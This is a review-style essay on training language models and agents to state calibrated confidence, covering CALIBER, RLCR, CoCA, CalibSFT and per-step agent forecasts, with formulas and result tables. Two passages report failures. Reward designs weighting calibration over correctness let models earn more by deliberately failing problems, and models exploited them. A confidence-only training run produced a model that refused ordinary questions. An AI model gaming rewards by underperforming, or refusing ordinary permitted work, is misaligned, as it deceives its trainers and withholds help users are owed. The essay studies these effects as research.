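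How accurately a forecaster can predict a model's success in advance depends on how much the model's results vary between attempts at the same task. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of about 37,000 maths questions. About 61% of the answers were to questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. If a model always solved 30% of its tasks, never solved another 30%, and solved each of the rest half the time, a perfect advance forecaster would have an AUROC of 0.92, so variation between attempts could not explain an AUROC close to 0.5.

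Scoring advance estimates against each task's success rate instead of a single outcome removes the luck. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, prove that this lowers the expected Brier score by exactly the average variance of the outcomes. In the example the variance is 0.20, so the perfect forecaster's score falls to zero, while a constant estimate of 60% would score 0.04. The drawback is that the model must attempt each task many times. Yang and colleagues used 100 attempts per question.

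They also show that even a perfect check of one answer can be a poor way to predict success over several tries. A model with a 40% chance of solving a problem on each try has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in four tries ($1 - 0.6^4$), but the grade of one failed try would suggest a chance of zero. On a set of competition maths problems, they predicted whether Qwen3-8B would succeed at least once in 16 tries. Predictions based on the true grade of one answer had a mean squared error of 0.125, compared with 0.027 for those from an imperfect probe that read only the question.

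### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

CALIBER builds on a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and then state a confidence $p$, and gave it the reward

$$R = y - (p-y)^2$$

The reward combines correctness with a penalty for miscalibration. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model states $p = q$, the expected reward is $q - q(1-q) = q^2$, so an answer more likely to be right earns more on average.

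Without the correctness term, the expected reward would be $-q(1-q)$. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success would earn -0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn zero, the highest reward possible. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the problem returns if the calibration term has more weight than correctness. With twice the weight, the expected reward is $q - 2q(1-q) = 2q^2 - q$. This is negative for $q$ between 0 and 50%, so a model would earn more by deliberately failing those problems. They report that models learned to exploit such rewards on practical datasets.

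RLCR greatly improved calibration on the kind of question used in training. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Training on correctness alone gave an ECE of 0.37, an AUROC of 0.50 and an accuracy of 63.0%. RLCR gave an ECE of 0.03, an AUROC of 0.69 and about the same accuracy (62.1%).

RLCR is known to be weak on unfamiliar material. Its ECE averaged 0.21 across six other question sets, which is much lower than the 0.46 from training on correctness alone but still high. The model could also be confident in contradictory answers. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer, the total often exceeded 100%.

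For each attempt $i$, CALIBER adds up four rewards with equal weight:

$$R_i = y_i + f_i + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{before},i} - \hat{s})^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{after},i} - y_i)^2\bigr]$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the reply has the required format, and the other terms count only if it does. The advance term does not encourage correct answers, because a model that always fails and always forecasts 0% receives the full reward for that term.

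*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCA, a method that trains a model to state its confidence before answering and, like CALIBER, scores that confidence against the success rate. In one test, the researchers instead trained a model on correctness first and then on confidence alone. Its replies became much shorter, and it began to refuse ordinary problems. Given a simple question about parallel vectors, it stated a confidence of 0.3% and asked for more context. CoCA avoids these failures by rewarding correctness and confidence at the same time.

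### Why the advance estimate came first

Finlay and colleagues found that the model did not learn to make the advance estimate properly if they used all the rewards from the start. Their training algorithm adds up the rewards for each of the 32 replies to a problem and makes replies with totals above the group's average more likely. A reward therefore has little influence if it is nearly the same for every reply in the group.

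Suppose half the replies are right, and the model writes an advance estimate of either 85% or 90%. The target is 50%, so the advance term is 0.8775 for an estimate of 85% and 0.84 for 90%, a difference of less than 0.04. The correctness term gives a right answer one point more than a wrong one. Whether a reply gets reinforced therefore depends almost entirely on its answer, and the small advantage of the better estimate has little effect. In practice, the advance estimates collapsed to a handful of values early in training and did not spread out again.

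To solve this, training started with a stage that rewarded only the advance estimate and the format. This stage lasted 400 of the 500 training steps for a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) and 100 for one with 30 billion (30B). By the end of it, the estimates varied enough for the reward to have an effect. The stage resembles the training that taught Li and colleagues' model to refuse, but it seems to have done no lasting harm. The 7B model ended with an accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 76.1% at the start and 78.9% after training on correctness alone.

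CoCA compares the confidence rewards and the correctness rewards separately, and applies each only to the part of the reply it scores. When Li and colleagues instead applied the combined reward to the whole reply, the AUROC on programming problems was 0.52, compared with 0.74 with separate rewards. On GSM8K, the ECE was 0.06 with either method, but the AUROC was 0.50 with the combined reward and 0.66 with separate ones.

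### A nearly perfect ECE from a constant estimate

Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, using the same models, training data and algorithm. None of the versions rewarded the parts of a reply separately, which puts CoCA at a disadvantage. The names ending in "lite" mark versions that leave out features of the original. COREA-lite trains after-the-fact confidence on the success rate, and DCPO-lite trains it on an equal mix of the success rate and the answer's own outcome. These are the results on 1,000 maths problems with numerical answers:

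| Method | ECE, 7B | Brier, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | Brier, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.114 | 0.787 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.115 | 0.811 |
| CoCA-lite (advance estimate) | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
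| CALIBER (later estimate only) | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |

CALIBER's scores here, and in all the paper's main comparisons, are for the estimate made after answering. At 7B, CALIBER was the best on all three measures. At 30B, its advantage mostly disappeared. RLCR had a slightly better Brier score there, but the difference of 0.005 is about what its slightly higher accuracy would produce by itself.

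At 30B, CALIBER and CoCA-lite had the lowest ECEs, at 0.022 and 0.023. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with varied estimates would get roughly 0.02 to 0.03 on a test of this size. But CALIBER's AUROC was 0.797 and CoCA-lite's was 0.508, so CoCA-lite's estimates were barely better than chance at separating the problems it would solve from those it would not. Finlay and colleagues describe these estimates as nearly constant.

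The published scores reveal what the constant was. If a model always states the same probability, its ECE is the distance between that number and its accuracy. CoCA-lite's results on the maths problems and on three other sets of questions all fit a constant estimate of about 80.5%:

| Questions | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Reported Brier score | Brier score of a constant 80.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
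| Maths | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The model seems to have learned its average success rate on the training problems and given that number every time. Its ECE was very low on similar problems and very high on SimpleQA, although its estimates were almost the same. It probably failed because it was trained without separate rewards, since Li and colleagues saw the same collapse on GSM8K when they removed those rewards.

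### Unfamiliar questions and swapped targets

All the training problems were maths, so GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA test whether calibration carries over to other subjects. To test the choice of targets, Finlay and colleagues also trained a version with the targets swapped, so that the advance estimate was trained on single outcomes and the later one on the success rate. The last column for each measure gives the best result from any single-estimate method, and that method may differ between rows.

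| Questions | Model | ECE: CALIBER | ECE: swapped | ECE: best single | AUROC: CALIBER | AUROC: swapped | AUROC: best single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7B | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.806 | 0.790 | 0.793 |
| | 30B | 0.022 | 0.087 | 0.023 | 0.797 | 0.739 | 0.811 |
| GPQA | 7B | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.585 | 0.600 | 0.622 |
| | 30B | 0.025 | 0.143 | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.725 | 0.733 |
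| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.121 | 0.809 | 0.800 | 0.840 |
| | 30B | 0.111 | 0.256 | 0.119 | 0.857 | 0.840 | 0.868 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.464 | 0.669 | 0.640 | 0.669 |
| | 30B | 0.399 | 0.536 | 0.374 | 0.673 | 0.698 | 0.683 |

CALIBER had a lower ECE than every single-estimate method in seven of the eight rows, but it had the best AUROC in only one and tied in another. On unfamiliar questions, it therefore mostly improved the overall level of confidence. On SimpleQA, for example, the 7B model's later estimates averaged about 35%, but it answered 5% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence accounts for its ECE of 0.296.

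Swapping the targets raised the ECE on all the unfamiliar sets. It affected AUROC less than one might expect, given that the swapped version had no incentive to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. This is probably because success varies more between questions than between attempts at the same question. If a model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others, an estimate of its success rate also predicts single answers well. The researchers sampled answers with little randomness during testing, which makes repeated attempts even more alike.

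On maths, GPQA and TriviaQA, swapping the targets raised ECE much more at 30B than at 7B, but the comparison at 30B is less fair. The swapped version trained for 400 steps in its first stage and 100 in its second, while CALIBER's 30B model trained for 100 and then 400. Some of the increase at 30B may come from these different schedules.

### The advance estimates that the main scores leave out

The paper's appendix gives CALIBER's average estimates before and after answering, separately for questions that the model got right and wrong:

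| Questions | 7B before: right, wrong | 7B after: right, wrong | 30B before: right, wrong | 30B after: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 78.5%, 62.6% | 83.5%, 54.5% | 93.6%, 91.2% | 86.8%, 64.6% |
| GPQA | 52.8%, 51.0% | 46.6%, 40.8% | 89.0%, 88.8% | 64.8%, 50.4% |
| TriviaQA | 64.1%, 51.4% | 81.3%, 54.0% | 89.9%, 88.5% | 79.7%, 52.5% |
| SimpleQA | 42.9%, 37.2% | 46.8%, 33.9% | 87.8%, 87.6% | 53.4%, 44.3% |

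The 7B model's advance estimates were informative on maths, averaging 16 points higher for problems it solved than for those it failed. In the example with success rates of 80% and 40%, a perfect forecaster would have a gap of 17 points. The 30B model's advance estimates were nearly the same for right and wrong answers on every set, and they were much too high. On maths they averaged about 93%, while the model solved 82% of the problems, so their ECE must be at least 0.11. The reported ECE of the later estimate was 0.022. On SimpleQA, the ECE of the advance estimates must be at least 0.82.

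Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER does well on unfamiliar questions because the advance estimate makes the model judge the question before it starts to reason. This may be true of the 7B model, but it seems unlikely to explain the 30B model's good results on GPQA, where the advance estimate was about 89% whether or not the model succeeded. They also propose using the change from the earlier estimate to the later one to measure how reasoning affects uncertainty. For the same reason, an operator of the 30B model would learn little more from this change than from the later estimate alone.

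CoCA's results are better evidence that training can improve advance estimates. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on maths and tested them on maths and other subjects. For the 3B model, ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths and AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.88. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.14 and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.73. A probe and a separate predictor, both trained on maths, did about as well as CoCA on maths but had lower AUROCs on factual questions.

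They also compared CoCA with RLCR on the 7B model. CoCA gave its estimate after about 10 tokens, while RLCR needed 840 on maths because it had to finish the answer first. CoCA had the higher AUROC on programming (0.74 against 0.67), even though the maximum AUROC is lower for an advance estimate. On maths, RLCR averaged 0.85 and CoCA 0.73, but the average gives equal weight to four tests, two of which are competitions with 30 problems each. CoCA's model got only one problem right on one of these competitions, so its AUROC of 0.57 there measures only how its estimate for that answer ranked against the rest. RLCR led by 0.91 to 0.86 on one of the two larger tests, and the methods tied at 0.66 on the other.

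### Models that start with a few high numbers

Reinforcement learning can reward only the estimates that a model actually writes. Wang and colleagues looked at three open reasoning models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% of their replies stated a confidence below 50%. If a model states the value $v$ with probability $\pi_v$, training pushes it towards or away from that value in proportion to

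$$\pi_v\,(u_v - \bar{u})$$

where $u_v$ is the average reward for stating $v$ and $\bar{u}$ is the average over everything the model states. Suppose the true chance of success is 30%, and the model states 95% in 99 replies out of 100 and 30% in the other one. The push towards 30% is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated the two values equally often.

In their training runs with RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, ECE fell from around 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC fell too, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models had mostly lowered their usual numbers. (On the maths benchmarks used for the final test, however, RLCR raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82, so the decline during training did not mean worse discrimination everywhere.)

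Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model imitates replies with corrected confidence numbers. Each target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that answer, which counts as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The researchers used the same number of examples for each target value, so the model learned to give the whole range of numbers. To avoid teaching it mistakes, they trained it on the reasoning only in replies with correct answers.

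Starting from CalibSFT improved the average ECE and AUROC of all five reinforcement learning methods tested. With RLCR, ECE on maths fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On unfamiliar subjects, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182 and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. The prompts asked for confidence at the end of the reply, so these results measure confidence after the model has attempted the task.

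On DROP, a set of questions about numbers and events in short passages, choosing a starting point by ECE would have meant picking the one that was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. DCPO without CalibSFT had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of only 0.59, because its confidence clustered around its accuracy of 83%. With CalibSFT, AUROC rose to 0.76, but ECE rose to 0.136 and the Brier score worsened from 0.133 to 0.165. CalibSFT would therefore probably have helped only a user who could adjust the estimates using past results.

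CalibSFT took a lot of compute because it required about 1.8 million sampled answers. It also does not work well without the reinforcement learning that follows. Used alone, it reduced ECE on unfamiliar subjects from 0.469 to 0.255, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

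## Telling hard tasks from failing attempts in agent forecasts

CALIBER and CoCA train models to estimate their chance of answering a single question correctly. An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded, so an updated estimate at every step would help its operator. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara trained small agents to state at each step the probability that the whole attempt would succeed.

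An operator could use these estimates to decide whether to attempt a task, which only requires knowing how hard the task is for the agent. Restarting an attempt makes sense only if a fresh attempt at the same task would probably do better, so the operator also needs to know how the current attempt is going. The operator cannot tell from a single AUROC whether the estimates reflect the task's difficulty, the state of the current attempt, or both.

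### How difficulty and step number raise AUROC

Suppose an agent attempts each of two tasks six times. It succeeds five times on the easy task and once on the hard one, and it always forecasts an 83% chance of success on the easy task and 17% on the hard one. Its ECE is only 0.003. Pairing each of the six successes with each of the six failures gives 36 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 25 pairs and ties in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 30/36, or 0.83.

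These estimates don't help identify the one failure on the easy task or the one success on the hard task, because all six attempts at a task have the same estimate. Comparing only attempts at the same task makes every pair a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Step number can also raise the AUROC. Suppose an agent solves a task in two steps on one attempt and fails after four steps on another. On both attempts, it states an 80% chance of success at the first step and lowers its estimate by 20 points at each later step. Scoring each estimate separately against the outcome of its attempt gives an AUROC of 0.75, because only the failed attempt lasts long enough for the estimate to fall to 40% and 20%. The two attempts have the same estimates at both steps they share.

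Hathidara therefore calculates four AUROCs, which differ in the steps they compare:

| AUROC | Steps compared | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a success with any step of a failure | Task difficulty, step number, foresight about the attempt |
| Between-task | The same, after replacing each estimate with its task's average | Task difficulty |
| Within-task | Steps from attempts at the same task | Step number, foresight about the attempt |
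| Depth-matched | Steps with the same number, from attempts at the same task | Foresight about the attempt |

The within-task and depth-matched scores use only tasks with at least one success and one failure. A baseline that ignores the agent and ranks earlier steps above later ones shows how much step number could contribute to any of the four scores.

### Rewarding an estimate at every step

Hathidara used three text environments. ALFWorld consists of household chores, TextWorld of text-adventure games and WebShop of purchases in a simulated online shop. The main agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. At each step it chose an action and then wrote its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In live training, each step earned the reward

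$$r_t = \bigl[1-(c_t-Y)^2\bigr] + 0.1\,\varphi(c_t) + 0.2\,e_t$$

where $c_t$ is the stated probability, $Y$ is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $e_t$ is 1 if the confidence is in the required format. The term in square brackets is the Brier reward. It depends on the final outcome because, as Hathidara argues, many routes can lead to success and it is often unclear whether a single step was correct.

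The term $\varphi(c) = 4c(1-c)$ is largest at 50% and keeps the estimates away from 0% and 100%. It also means that the true probability no longer earns the most. If the true chance is $p$, the best estimate is

$$c = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4}$$

so an agent does best to state 14% for an attempt that is certain to fail. Hathidara also tried a term that rewards estimates far from the average for the same task. Each term was tested with the ordinary Brier reward and with a balanced one, in which successes and failures at a task count equally.

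### Training on recorded episodes

The form of training that used less compute taught the agent from recordings. Hathidara recorded the untrained agent playing each game once, cut the recording into steps, and had the model write eight replies to each situation. The model earned reward for repeating the recorded action and for stating a confidence close to the recorded outcome. Training never played out the model's own choices, and it scored the confidence in all eight replies against the same outcome.

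| Environment | Pooled AUROC, untrained | Pooled AUROC, trained | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

Training raised the AUROC in all three environments, but some of the gain came from teaching the model to give an estimate at all, because Hathidara counted a missing estimate as 50%. On the steps where the untrained model gave an estimate, its AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. The WebShop result is uncertain because only about 20 of the test steps came from successful episodes.

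A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. When Hathidara statistically removed what these two features could explain, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained confidence was close to chance, so the trained estimates contained some information beyond the two features. But the experiment had only one recording per game, so it could not show whether that information concerned the task or the attempt.

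The relationship between step count and failure depends on which runs are compared. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of 19 coding agents, found that each agent took more steps on harder tasks, which makes failed runs look longer in comparisons across tasks. But when the study compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer.

### Training on live episodes

In live training, the agent attempted each task six times and learned from its own results. The algorithm made a step more or less likely according to

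$$A_{i,t} = (Y_i - \bar{Y}) + (r_{i,t} - \bar{r})$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the six attempts that succeeded and $\bar{r}$ is their average step reward. A step therefore benefited both from belonging to a successful attempt and from having a better estimate than usual for that task.

Hathidara tested the agents on 128 new ALFWorld tasks, several times each. The AUROCs in this table cover the first three steps, where the step-number baseline is at chance. "Format only" is a control that received no reward for calibration.

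| Training | ECE, all steps | ECE, first three steps | Pooled AUROC | Between-task AUROC | Within-task AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.689 | 0.825 | 0.606 (0.515–0.696) |
| Format only | 0.429 | 0.290 | 0.708 | 0.858 | 0.571 (0.484–0.657) |
| Brier, pull towards 50% | 0.115 | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.862 | 0.585 (0.483–0.680) |
| Balanced Brier, pull towards 50% | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.765 | 0.856 | 0.657 (0.582–0.733) |
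| Brier, spread around average | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.790 | 0.897 | 0.661 (0.568–0.757) |
| Balanced Brier, spread around average | 0.053 | 0.133 | 0.737 | 0.848 | 0.587 (0.486–0.688) |

ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with every calibration reward. The agents succeeded on about 20% of their attempts, but only about 5% of steps came from successful ones, because failed attempts usually lasted much longer. The untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement in ECE came from learning the base rate.

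The Brier scores support this. Over all steps, the four trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as constant estimates at the base rate. In the first three steps, they scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the 0.151 to 0.162 of constant estimates.

Which reward gives the lowest ECE depends on which steps one counts. Agents trained with the pull towards 50% gave estimates that averaged 18% to 19% in the first three steps, which was about right, and 16% over all steps, which was much too high. Agents trained to spread their estimates gave averages of 10% to 11% early on, which was too low, but were closer to the base rate over all steps.

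### Better ranking of tasks but not of attempts

All four calibration rewards clearly improved pooled AUROC in the first three steps, by 0.05 to 0.10. Between-task AUROC also rose with each reward, but the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero only for the unbalanced Brier reward with spread, where the gain was 0.072.

Before the experiment, Hathidara chose the within-task AUROC, computed over the first three steps, as the main measure, and no version met the criterion for success. Two values in the table are higher than the untrained agent's, but they cover different sets of tasks. On the 7 to 13 tasks that had mixed outcomes both before and after training, the within-task AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.09, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

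After training, the depth-matched AUROC over whole episodes changed by between -0.026 and +0.052, and all four intervals included zero. The largest upper limit was 0.143, so a moderate improvement remains possible. The untrained agent already had a depth-matched AUROC of 0.633 (interval 0.565 to 0.715), so its confidence contained some information about how an attempt was going. Training did not detectably add to that information.

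Training had a clearer effect on the estimate at the first step. The agent writes this estimate after choosing an action but before seeing the result, so it is close to an advance estimate. Its pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The within-task AUROC stayed at chance, as expected when every attempt at a task starts from the same situation.

Luck during the attempts explains little of the remaining error. The untrained agent failed 90 of the 128 tasks every time and solved 18 every time. If the observed success rates are the true ones, a perfect advance forecaster would have an AUROC of about 0.98.

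After a few steps, the trained agents were no better than the untrained agent at selecting tasks. If an operator kept only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, 36.2% of the untrained agent's attempts would succeed, compared with 34.9% to 36.2% for the trained agents. The untrained agent could already rank tasks after some feedback, so training mainly helped by making some of that ranking available a step or two earlier.

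In a live test in TextWorld, the trained agent's estimates over the first three steps were about as good as chance at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. On tasks with mixed outcomes in both tests, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.070 (interval 0.010 to 0.130), from slightly worse than chance to 0.506. The control trained only on format reached 0.517.

Hathidara trained each live version only once, so differences between rewards may partly reflect chance in training. The tasks were text games with at most 30 steps and a list of allowed actions. A larger, 14-billion-parameter agent showed a pooled gain of 0.032, but the interval included zero. Too few of its tasks had mixed outcomes for a useful within-task comparison. In live WebShop tests, the agents succeeded less than 2% of the time.

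### Pooled scores in earlier studies

The separation also affects how one should read studies that report only pooled AUROCs. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, write the pooled score as a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{same task}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different tasks}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of success–failure pairs in which the same agent attempted the same task. In the example with estimates of 83% and 17%, $w$ is 10/36. With 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, $w$ falls to 0.6%, so ranking every same-task pair correctly would by itself raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.003. Foresight about attempts can also improve comparisons between different tasks, but we can't tell from the pooled score whether it has.

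With one attempt per task, $w$ is zero. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that such data alone cannot show whether a predictor has learned anything about the attempt. This limitation applies to Kaddour and colleagues' data on coding agents. It matters little for the agents' advance estimates, which should reflect difficulty. But Gemini's AUROC rose during the work, and this may be only because the model learned more about how hard the tasks were. The same is possible for the OpenAI models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* whose AUROC rose as they worked.

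In *Last Step Matters*, the verbal confidence of web-searching agents had an average AUROC of at most 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. These scores also mix tasks of different difficulty, although the researchers ran each task eight times and could have compared attempts at the same task.

Checkpoints such as "halfway through" create another problem, because a predictor that sees 40 steps at that point can infer that the run will last 80. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor and found an AUROC of 0.630 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.566 at a fixed step with a similar amount of work visible. Predicting from final length alone gave 0.614. Kaddour and colleagues also used fractional checkpoints, but most of their scores were so close to chance that knowing the length can't have helped much.

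Studies with repeated attempts usually find that predictors are much worse at telling which attempts at a task will succeed than their pooled scores suggest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor on the first five turns of coding runs by Llama agents, and its AUROC was 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within tasks. A score based only on how often the agent failed each task reached 0.945 pooled. Bulut's probe on a reasoning model's activations after four tokens scored 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports 0.799 pooled and 0.583 within questions for a certainty score based on token probabilities. None of these signals is verbal confidence, so a model's own written estimates could do better.

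Comparing different models on the same task introduces another confound, the models' overall ability. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, trained predictors on runs by seven coding models that reached AUROCs of about 0.60 within tasks. Ranking the models by overall ability gave 0.72. When a weaker model succeeded and a stronger one failed, the predictors ranked the pair correctly only 42% of the time, so they had probably learned to recognise the weaker models.

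Information about difficulty still helps in deciding where to spend computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget. Ranking tasks by another model's success rate and the number of tokens an attempt uses led to up to 3.5 times as many solved tasks as taking them in turn. Stopping runs that looked likely to fail brought no further gain. In one set of runs, early stopping began to help only when the within-task AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, but the early predictors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

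A forecast based on difficulty can also lead an operator to retry the wrong attempts, as Shi and Assunção point out. In the example with two tasks, an operator who restarts every attempt rated 17% will retry the hard task, where a new attempt succeeds one time in six. The failed attempt on the easy task is rated 83%, so the operator leaves it alone, although a retry would succeed five times out of six.
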